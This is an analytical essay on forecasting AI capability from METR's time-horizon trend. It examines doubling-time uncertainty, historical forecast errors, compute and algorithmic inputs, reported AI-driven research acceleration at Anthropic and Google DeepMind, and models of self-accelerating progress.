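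The threshold needs as much care as the doubling time. METR counts working time, so using the 730 hours in a calendar month would wrongly add 2.1 doublings, or nine months at the middle rate. The dates also assume a 50% success rate. Since 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, models would need another 2 to 2.6 doublings, or nine to 11 months, to reach 80% success at the same task.

A newer starting value would leave less to extrapolate, but METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours, and the value for Claude Mythos Preview is 17.4 hours. Faisal gives about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. If that means 40 hours in September 2026, when outside researchers were already testing the model, 2.1 doublings remain to reach a working month. They would take seven months at the fastest rate and nine at the middle one, which gives a date between April and June 2027, close to the dates calculated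 from Claude Opus 4.6. But this starting value is rounded and second-hand, so the examples below keep the 12 hours, for which METR has published an interval.

### How an error in the doubling time grows

METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. A working month is 3.8 doublings away, so the trend would reach it in 13 to 20 months, between March and October 2027. According to Metavert, METR's estimate after its March 2026 correction is 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. Using those figures moves the dates by less than two weeks.

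The uncertainty in the date grows in proportion to the number of doublings. For the working year, the same interval gives a wait of 26 to 39 months, so the range widens from seven months to 13. The uncertainty in the horizon at a fixed date grows much faster. If two forecasters start from the same value but use doubling times T₁ and T₂, the ratio between their forecasts after a time t is:

2^(t/T₁ − t/T₂)

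This ratio itself grows exponentially, as the next table shows for a start at 12 hours.

| Time after February 2026 | Horizon at 161 days | Horizon at 131 days | Horizon at 107 days | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 58 hours | 83 hours | 128 hours | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 1.7 working months | 3.4 working months | 8.2 working months | 4.9 |
| 4 years | 3.2 working years | 14 working years | 77 working years | 24 |

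A forecaster can be fairly confident about roughly when models will reach a time horizon of one working month, yet have almost no idea how long their horizon will be in 2030. The same forecast looks much more precise when it is stated as a date rather than a horizon.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 13 to 20 months assumes that the starting value is exactly 12 hours. If that value is wrong by a factor of k, the date moves by T · log₂(k), where T is the doubling time, regardless of how far away the threshold is. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the wait is 21 months from the low end of Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (5.3 hours) and 6 months from the high end (66 hours). For a threshold this close, the starting value is therefore a larger source of error than the doubling time.

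Systematic errors in the starting value also shift the projected date. The error ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, would shift it by five months. METR's correction, which lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, shifted it by five weeks. Cheating could also have made the starting value too high. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes.

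A different set of tasks can give a very different starting value for the same model. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure, and a doubling time of 4.8 months. With these values, the formula gives a wait of ten months, so models would reach a horizon of one working month in December 2026, half a year earlier than under METR's central estimate. Both dates may be right, each for its own kind of task.

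The assumed curve may also be wrong. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 4.3 months, the trend reaches the working month after 14 months instead of 16. If each takes 10% longer, it gets there after 19. The trend reaches the working year after 23 months in the first case and 44 in the second. If today's data can't distinguish between these curves, forecasts for the working year that fit the data equally well can differ by almost two years.

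A sudden change in the growth rate can make any fitted curve useless. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. These forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers. Previously, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. This one estimate of the current pace moved that forecast by about a year.

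The last omission is the possibility that the threshold lies beyond any task METR has tested. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that very long tasks may differ in kind from shorter ones. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging between several workers, but they can split a month-long project, and they nearly always split one that takes years. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, AI agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. The measured horizon would then rise sharply.

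Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague suggests measuring long tasks by how long a large team would need, since the time one person would need could soon grow super-exponentially. The precision of the instructions also matters. By early 2026, agents working from very precise specifications had written a web browser and a compiler that would have taken a person weeks or months. A forecast of "month-long tasks" could therefore come true years earlier under one interpretation than under another.

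### What cost trends show about forecast errors

AI has only a few years of time-horizon data, but other technologies have decades of records against which researchers can test trend forecasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and studied the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. They described each with a random walk with drift:

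y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n_t is a random shock. Without shocks, the cost falls exponentially. The usual alternative is to fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat each year's deviation from it as temporary. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so if a cost falls unusually far this year, the next forecast starts from the new, lower level instead of returning to the old line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the near future.

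There is a case for starting an AI projection from the latest record rather than from the fitted line, because later models can build on a real breakthrough. But a lucky test score doesn't carry over, so when the newest measurement is as uncertain as Claude Opus 4.6's, it is safer to look at several recent records together.

In a random walk, forecasts go wrong for two reasons: new shocks accumulate, and the drift estimated from past data is never exactly right. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is:

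E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, and the formula needs m to be greater than 3. The τ inside the brackets comes from the accumulating shocks, and τ²/m comes from the error in the drift (the estimated growth rate). With five yearly changes, the typical error (the square root of this formula) is 1.5 times K one year ahead, 4.5 times K after five years and 7.7 times K after ten. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast reaches further into the future than its data reach into the past, most of the expected squared error comes from the growth rate. For a trend fitted to three years of AI progress, this applies to any forecast more than three years ahead.

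Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates using only the data available then. At each date, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and predicted every later year in the data, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts. Once they allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the following year, which makes long-range errors larger, the errors for different technologies and forecast lengths followed the same distribution. The records included several abrupt changes of trend, but these were not large or frequent enough to make forecasting hopeless.

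The method gives a probability instead of a single date. For example, Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Expert opinion doesn't come with a tested error range, and it can be wrong in the same direction for a long time. Forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

These results probably make trends look somewhat more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at each one's full record, which a forecaster would not have had partway through. Nuclear power, whose cost rose, was among the 13 they left out. They also studied costs, not the performance of a product on tests that change every year or two.

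They also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, with K rising by about 0.76 for each extra unit of yearly improvement. The fastest in their data was DNA sequencing, which improved at a continuous rate of 0.84 a year. METR's doubling time of 131 days corresponds to a rate of 1.9. If the pattern holds that far outside the data, we should expect very large surprises in the time horizon.

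### Moore's law

The best-known long-lived exponential in technology is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later led the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Other measures of computer hardware also improved exponentially. Farmer and Lafond's data on transistor cost cover 38 years, in which the cost fell at a continuous rate of 0.50 a year, halving about every 17 months. It halved nearly 27 times in all, falling by a factor of roughly 100 million. By comparison, METR's trend covers about 14 doublings in seven years, from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

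Even such a steady trend can produce sizeable forecast errors. The typical yearly shock to transistor costs was 0.24. With ten years of data, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 3.4 for a forecast ten years ahead, while the cost itself falls by a factor of about 150 over those ten years. The forecaster would get the scale of the change right, but the date would typically be off by two and a half years in either direction.

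Moore's law shows that exponential growth can continue for dozens of doublings, but people cite it because it lasted, so we can't use it to estimate how often trends last that long. The growth may not be exactly exponential, either. Farmer and Lafond cite studies of computing over longer periods that suggest super-exponential improvement, with a constant rate as a reasonable approximation for spans of 50 years or less.

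### METR's trend against later measurements

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, so the trend can now be checked against more than a year and a half of later results. The best model METR had tested by then was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, whose horizon METR puts at 60 minutes on its version 1.1 tasks. The table starts from that 60-minute horizon and doubles it every seven months.

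| Date | Model | Projected horizon | Measured horizon | Measured divided by projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.2 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3 hours | 12.0 hours | 3.7 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 4.0 hours | 17.4 hours | 4.4 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 6.6 hours | about 40 hours | about 6 |

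The projections are wrong by a growing factor, which points to a wrong growth rate. A wrong starting value would have made them all wrong by about the same factor. The last row uses different tasks and a rounded figure, but the pattern was clear in the earlier rows. Growth from one hour to 40 hours in 19 months is 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.6 months.

The original confidence interval for the doubling time ran from 166 to 240 days, which means the horizon should have taken between 29 and 42 months to grow from one hour to 40, but it took only 19. The interval covered uncertainty about the past trend but not the possibility that the pace would change. Projecting with the 143-day doubling time that METR had found for 2024 models gives about 16 hours for September 2026, which is still too low but much closer.

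These revisions moved the forecast date for the working month two years earlier. The seven-month trend in early 2025 put it in June 2029, but by late 2026, newer measurements put it in the spring of 2027.

### Forecasts that were too slow

A careful extrapolation can go out of date within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the best measured horizon at the end of the year. It was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. On 5 March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be more than 100 hours.

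The time horizon would have to double every three and a half months to go from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of December. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours in September, it had already reached Cotra's original 80th percentile more than three months before the end of the year. But at 3.6 months per doubling, 40 hours in September becomes only about 80 by the end of December, so the revised guess may be a little high.

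An even shorter-lived forecast concerned models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Researchers fitted a trend to models from 2019 to April 2026 and predicted that these models' time horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated that the model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because their tasks were barely hard enough to measure GPT-6 Astra, but even the low end of their wider range, eight minutes, is above the seven minutes they had predicted for 2028.

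Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but a model reached that in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October.

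Todd's own benchmark forecasts were far too low. In August 2025, Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd blames two mistakes. The first was forecasting a rate halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, when the faster trend continued. The second was treating a rise from 2% to 4% as small, although it is as large on a logarithmic scale as a rise from 10% to 20%. The logarithmic comparison works only for low scores, since a score of 60% cannot double.

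The largest miss in Todd's review came from a survey of experts, not from extending a trend. The median guess among more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where the forecast was 62% and models scored 82%. The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was higher than Todd's for 2026, so even well-informed forecasters differed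 by more than a year on the same benchmark.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts were too high. In 2025 there were serious arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) would bring very rapid progress. According to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), this could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was two hours and 17 minutes. Growth did speed up, with the doubling time falling from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, but there was no big jump. The first measured horizon above eight hours came six months later, with Claude Opus 4.6.

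*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress in capability than occurred. Its date for a four-hour 80% horizon was too early, and it predicted a score of 85% on a benchmark of software problems by the end of August 2025. A reader in the discussion started by tdo pointed out that the best score was about 75%. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which still makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

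Company leaders were also slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given quite accurate forecasts.

Most of the recorded errors are underestimates, but they are far from independent. Forecasters who relied on the pre-2024 trend missed the same acceleration, so a hundred low forecasts are little better evidence than one that the next forecast will be low. Correcting for past underestimates would have helped in early 2026, but it would have made the forecast worse for anyone who had already accepted the case for an eight-hour horizon in mid-2025.

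Overconfidence is a problem in both directions. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people questions about AI in 2027 and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers. They could make a range as wide as they liked, even 0 to 100%, which was certain to be right. Yet on one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall within more than half of them.

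## What must continue for the trend to continue

METR's trend line predicts a model's time horizon from its release date alone, but AI becomes more capable because developers use more computing power, find better algorithms, add more reinforcement learning and hire more researchers, all of which require money. The date has been a good predictor because these inputs have grown at fairly steady rates. Anyone who extends the line assumes that the inputs will keep growing at those rates, or that faster growth in one will make up for slower growth in another.

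### How inputs produce a steady trend

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats AI capability as the product of two quantities. One is training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. The other is the effect of "compute multipliers", better algorithms that get the same result from less computation. Suppose that the time horizon h rises with a fixed power of this product:

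h = k · (C · M)^γ

C is training compute, M is the combined compute multiplier, and k and γ are constants. If r stands for a continuous growth rate, then:

r_h = γ · (r_C + r_M)

When compute and multipliers both grow exponentially, r_C and r_M are constant, so r_h is also constant and the horizon has a fixed doubling time. The doubling time can stay fixed even with strongly diminishing returns. If γ is 0.5, the product of compute and multipliers must quadruple each time the horizon doubles, so ten doublings require about a million-fold increase. The trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart only because the inputs also grow exponentially.

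Training compute for frontier models has grown three- to fourfold a year, and a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 a year. The similarity between these rates doesn't prove that compute alone drives the trend. Algorithms also improved over the same years, and research staff and spending grew, so the horizon would probably follow a fairly smooth curve when plotted against any of these inputs. To learn how much each input contributes, researchers need periods in which the inputs grow at different rates.

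### If compute growth slows

Growth in compute is easier to doubt than growth in the other inputs because compute is so expensive. At 3.5 times a year, training compute grows by a factor of 150 in four years. Chips don't get cheaper nearly that fast, so spending has to rise steeply, and sustaining this growth in compute beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

Suppose that compute grows 3.5-fold a year, multipliers grow threefold, and the horizon doubles every seven months. The formula then gives a γ of about 0.51. If compute growth drops to 1.5-fold a year, the effect depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. It could, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The table shows how long models would take to go from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour one (a working month).

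| Case | Doubling time | Wait for a working month |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing 3.5-fold a year | 7 months | 27 months |
| Compute slows to 1.5-fold, algorithms unaffected | 10.9 months | 42 months |
| Compute slows to 1.5-fold, algorithms slow in proportion | 21.6 months | 82 months |

The same slowdown in compute growth delays the milestone by 15 months if algorithms keep improving at the old rate, and by more than four and a half years if they don't. Delays are longer for more distant milestones. A horizon of one working year would arrive about two and a half years late in the first case and nine years late in the second. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow therefore also needs a view on how much algorithmic progress depends on compute.

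Much of the money for compute comes from customers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Todd explains this apparently super-exponential growth without assuming that any company sped up. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total has grown faster as Anthropic's share of it has risen.

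Combined revenue can accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate. If one company earns 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns 5 and grows tenfold, their total grows 3.8-fold in the first year, 4.3-fold in the second and 5.4-fold in the third. The acceleration stops once the faster company makes up nearly all of the total, which then grows at about that company's rate. Charts of record-setting models can bend upward for a similar reason. If a company on a steeper trend overtakes the leader, the record starts to rise faster even though neither company has sped up.

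### One-off gains and lasting changes of rate

A trend can speed up for a while and then return to its old rate. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months, then every 3.5 months for two years, then every seven months again. The fast period produces 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, which leaves the horizon about 11 times as long as it would have been. After that, models stay two years ahead of the old trend. If the 3.5-month rate had continued, their lead would have kept growing by a month every month.

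Reinforcement learning is a plausible source of such a one-off gain. The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to the arrival of reasoning models also coincided with heavier reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of use, so we can't tell from its date which of them caused it. Comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, is more informative. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. METR's time horizons were about nine minutes for GPT-4o and an hour and a half for o3, a difference of more than three doublings.

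Compute for reinforcement learning can't grow faster than total training compute forever. If it takes up 1% of a developer's training compute, the developer can raise its share at most a hundredfold. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total. In early 2026, some forecasters therefore expected the time horizon to return to roughly its old seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would account for a large part of the spending.

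The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, but the forecast could still come true in 2027. Even if the forecast is right about reinforcement learning, a new source of progress could take over when the old one runs out, and METR's chart would then show no slowdown.

### The break in pretraining loss

If only reinforcement learning had improved, pretraining loss would have changed little. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, contains the company's own record of this loss. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A perplexity of four means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

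*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how well each model predicts code from OpenAI's codebase. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Measured by perplexity, the yearly improvement rose from about 2% to about 14%.

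Standard scaling laws make the break more surprising. They describe loss with a formula such as L = E + a · C^(−b), where C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and a and b are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above E, so each reduction is smaller than the last. Steady growth in compute should therefore produce a slowdown. Either the algorithms or data must have changed, or the rate at which OpenAI was scaling up must have.

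gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then made use of computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. A catch-up distorts the comparison of slopes in two ways, because the stalled years flatten the early part of the line and the backlog steepens the later part.

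The distortion can be large. Suppose research produces enough improvements to lower the loss by 0.05 every year. A company applies them in the first two years, applies none in the next two, and applies all three years' worth in the fifth. A line fitted to the first four years falls by 0.025 a year. In the fifth year the loss falls by 0.15, six times as fast, although the pace of research never changed. An ordinary backlog could therefore account for most of a sevenfold break, though this doesn't prove that gw is right. Loss figures for 2027 should help settle the matter, because the gains from a backlog are temporary.

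Pretraining loss also doesn't measure finished models. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn skills including writing code and solving scientific problems. GPT-4o and o3 show how much capability can rise without an improvement in pretraining loss. It also seems possible for loss to improve without a matching rise in capability, since capability indices, including the ECI, don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use a longer output. Predicting the next piece of text is a single step, whereas on most benchmarks a model can write out its reasoning. Until researchers have tested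 this idea, converting "seven times faster" into a doubling time for the horizon is unjustified.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that progress has sped up comes from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

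The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index can support this comparison because the ratio of two rates of increase doesn't depend on the index's zero or unit. The estimate does depend on other analysis choices, which move it between 1.1 and 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

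The data may also contain a one-off gain. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump with the arrival of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. But the unreleased models continue to improve faster than the old trend, which counts against a return to the old rate. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a change of slope, and found a good match with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before Mythos. If that is right, the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate.

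METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check this guess properly and must partly rely on METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR's report also concerns tasks that a computer can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated as much.

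### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress by helping researchers, it must have made their work much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, estimated the effect in two steps.

The doubling has to come entirely from compute multipliers, because training compute is growing no faster than before. Let s be the speed-up in overall progress and q the speed-up in the growth of multipliers. Then r_C + q · r_M = s · (r_C + r_M), which gives:

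q = s + (s − 1) · r_C / r_M

If compute and multipliers used to grow at the same rate, multipliers must grow three times as fast as before to double overall progress. If compute grew half as fast as multipliers, they must grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

The other step is to convert multipliers into labour. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so doubling their labour doesn't double the rate of discovery. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in which case the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Multiplying that rate by q, which is between two and three, therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times today's labour because researchers make the easiest improvements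 first, and later ones take more work.

This figure is far less certain than the speed-up behind it. With equal growth rates for compute and multipliers, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies 2.6 times the labour, and its high figure of 3 implies 25 times. The result is equally sensitive to the assumption that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. If the rate rises with labour to the power 0.3 instead of 0.5, a q of two to three requires between 10 and 39 times the labour. With a power of 0.7, it requires 2.7 to 4.8 times.

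Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculation. But such reports need careful interpretation, since people may mean different things by a speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines a fourfold speed-up as Anthropic valuing AI's help as much as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. When Anthropic suggested a figure of four in spring 2026, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

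### A steady trend at Google DeepMind

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports a different experience at Google DeepMind. In October 2026, the company said that AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

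A month later the company's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. In an interview that appeared in Arabic on 29 November (Morris, 2026, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, "DeepMind: our AI models improve themselves"), he called the lab's use of AI to build successor models a major factor in its recent gains.

The two statements can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company needs more and more research effort to keep progress steady. AI could supply much of that effort without changing the trend, and progress would slow if that help stopped. A steady trend therefore doesn't show that AI contributes little to research. But it is evidence against the idea that AI's contribution already outweighs the growing difficulty everywhere, and a reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

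### When each doubling takes less time

If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the growth rate can itself grow. Let A be the level of AI technology and g its growth rate:

g = g₀ · (A / A₀)^ε

A₀ and g₀ are the starting values. When ε is zero, growth is exponential. When ε is negative, each advance makes the next one slower. When ε is positive, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, so doubling times shrink. For example, if ε is about 0.15, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

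Such doublings add up to a finite total. If the first takes a time T, the sum is:

T · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ...) = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

Infinitely many doublings take a total of ten times as long as the first. The table shows this for a time horizon that starts at 12 hours and takes four months to double the first time.

| Doublings | Time if each takes 10% less | Time at a steady 4 months | Horizon reached |
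|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 24 hours |
| 5 | 16 months | 20 months | about 10 working weeks |
| 10 | 26 months | 40 months | about 6 working years |
| 20 | 35 months | 80 months | about 6,300 working years |
| 50 | 39.8 months | 200 months | about 6.8 trillion working years |

For the first five doublings, the curves differ by less than four months, but the formula's later results are absurd. The fiftieth doubling would take about 17 hours and the hundredth about five minutes, but a large training run takes months, and no one has a task that would take a person trillions of years. Something the formula leaves out must start to limit progress long before month 40. The infinity at that date is a sign that the model no longer applies, not that anything will become infinite.

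The date also depends heavily on the assumed shrinkage. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the total is 80 months instead of 40. If each takes 15% less, the total is 27 months. If the doubling time doesn't shrink, there is no such date.

The AI Futures Project used curves of this kind for *AI 2027*, including one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Part of its reasoning was that an AI able to do everything a human expert can do could handle tasks of any length, so at some point the horizon has to grow faster than any exponential. METR's formula allows this, because the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β), which grows without limit as β approaches zero. A β of zero means only that longer tasks are no harder than shorter ones, so an AI with finite abilities could have an infinite horizon. But we can't infer from this when β will reach zero, or why each doubling should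 take 10% less time until then.

Critics objected that in such a model, today's capability has very little influence on the forecast. From a horizon of 12 hours, the curve in the table reaches a working month after 13 months. If the starting horizon were 12 seconds, it would take 32 months. A 3,600-fold shorter starting horizon would therefore delay the result by 19 months, compared with 47 on a steady exponential, and both curves would reach infinity in month 40. The forecast depends almost entirely on how quickly the doubling times are assumed to shrink, and past horizons give only weak evidence about that.

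### Whether the feedback is strong enough

A better approach is to estimate the feedback from its parts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of human researchers. In the model, the rate of progress depends on research output R and on the technology already reached:

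dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and is unrelated to the β in METR's regression. The parameter λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, and δ is a constant. AI raises R through capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and through efficiency, the work it does per unit of compute.

Research needs many kinds of task, so neither making AI more efficient nor widening the range of tasks it can do is enough alone. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do some essential tasks, the humans who do them limit the pace of research. If it can do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power is divided among more of them. Tadepalli defines the return on each improvement as the number of doublings it delivers when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates without end only if both returns are above 1,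 which in this model is also the condition for A to become infinite in finite time.

Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, partly from METR's time-horizon trend. The estimate for the efficiency return is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that drew each uncertain quantity at random from its plausible range, self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of cases. The share was 0% among the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest, so longer time horizons alone can't show whether acceleration would sustain itself.

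The central estimate also implies that growth would accelerate slowly at first. With a return of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.07, or about 5%. Such an "explosion" could look much like a steady exponential for years. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a compute shortage would stop the process.

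Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers that possibility in light of the Anthropic assessment and divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The assessment made Davidson much more confident in the first stage, because AI seems to have added a great deal of labour during only about two years' worth of progress by past standards.

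Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the view that extra labour is nearly useless without more chips. But this is limited evidence that labour can replace compute, and Davidson still finds it plausible that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. If so, the doubling time would shorten for a while and then stop shrinking, and METR's chart would show a steeper straight line instead of a curve that keeps bending upward.

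## From test results to ordinary work

An employer could not tell from METR's trend how much of a job AI can do, even if the trend continued for years. The test tasks come with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, but much ordinary work has neither. OpenAI and Google have released figures on their own staff's use of AI, which now allow a rough estimate of the difference between test results and ordinary work.

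### What the tests leave out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that neither people nor models need background knowledge of a particular project. In most jobs, people rely on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and code they already know, but the people METR times have none of these. Kwa and colleagues define a task's length as the time it takes someone who knows the field but has no context specific to the task. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or freelance contractor could finish in two hours.

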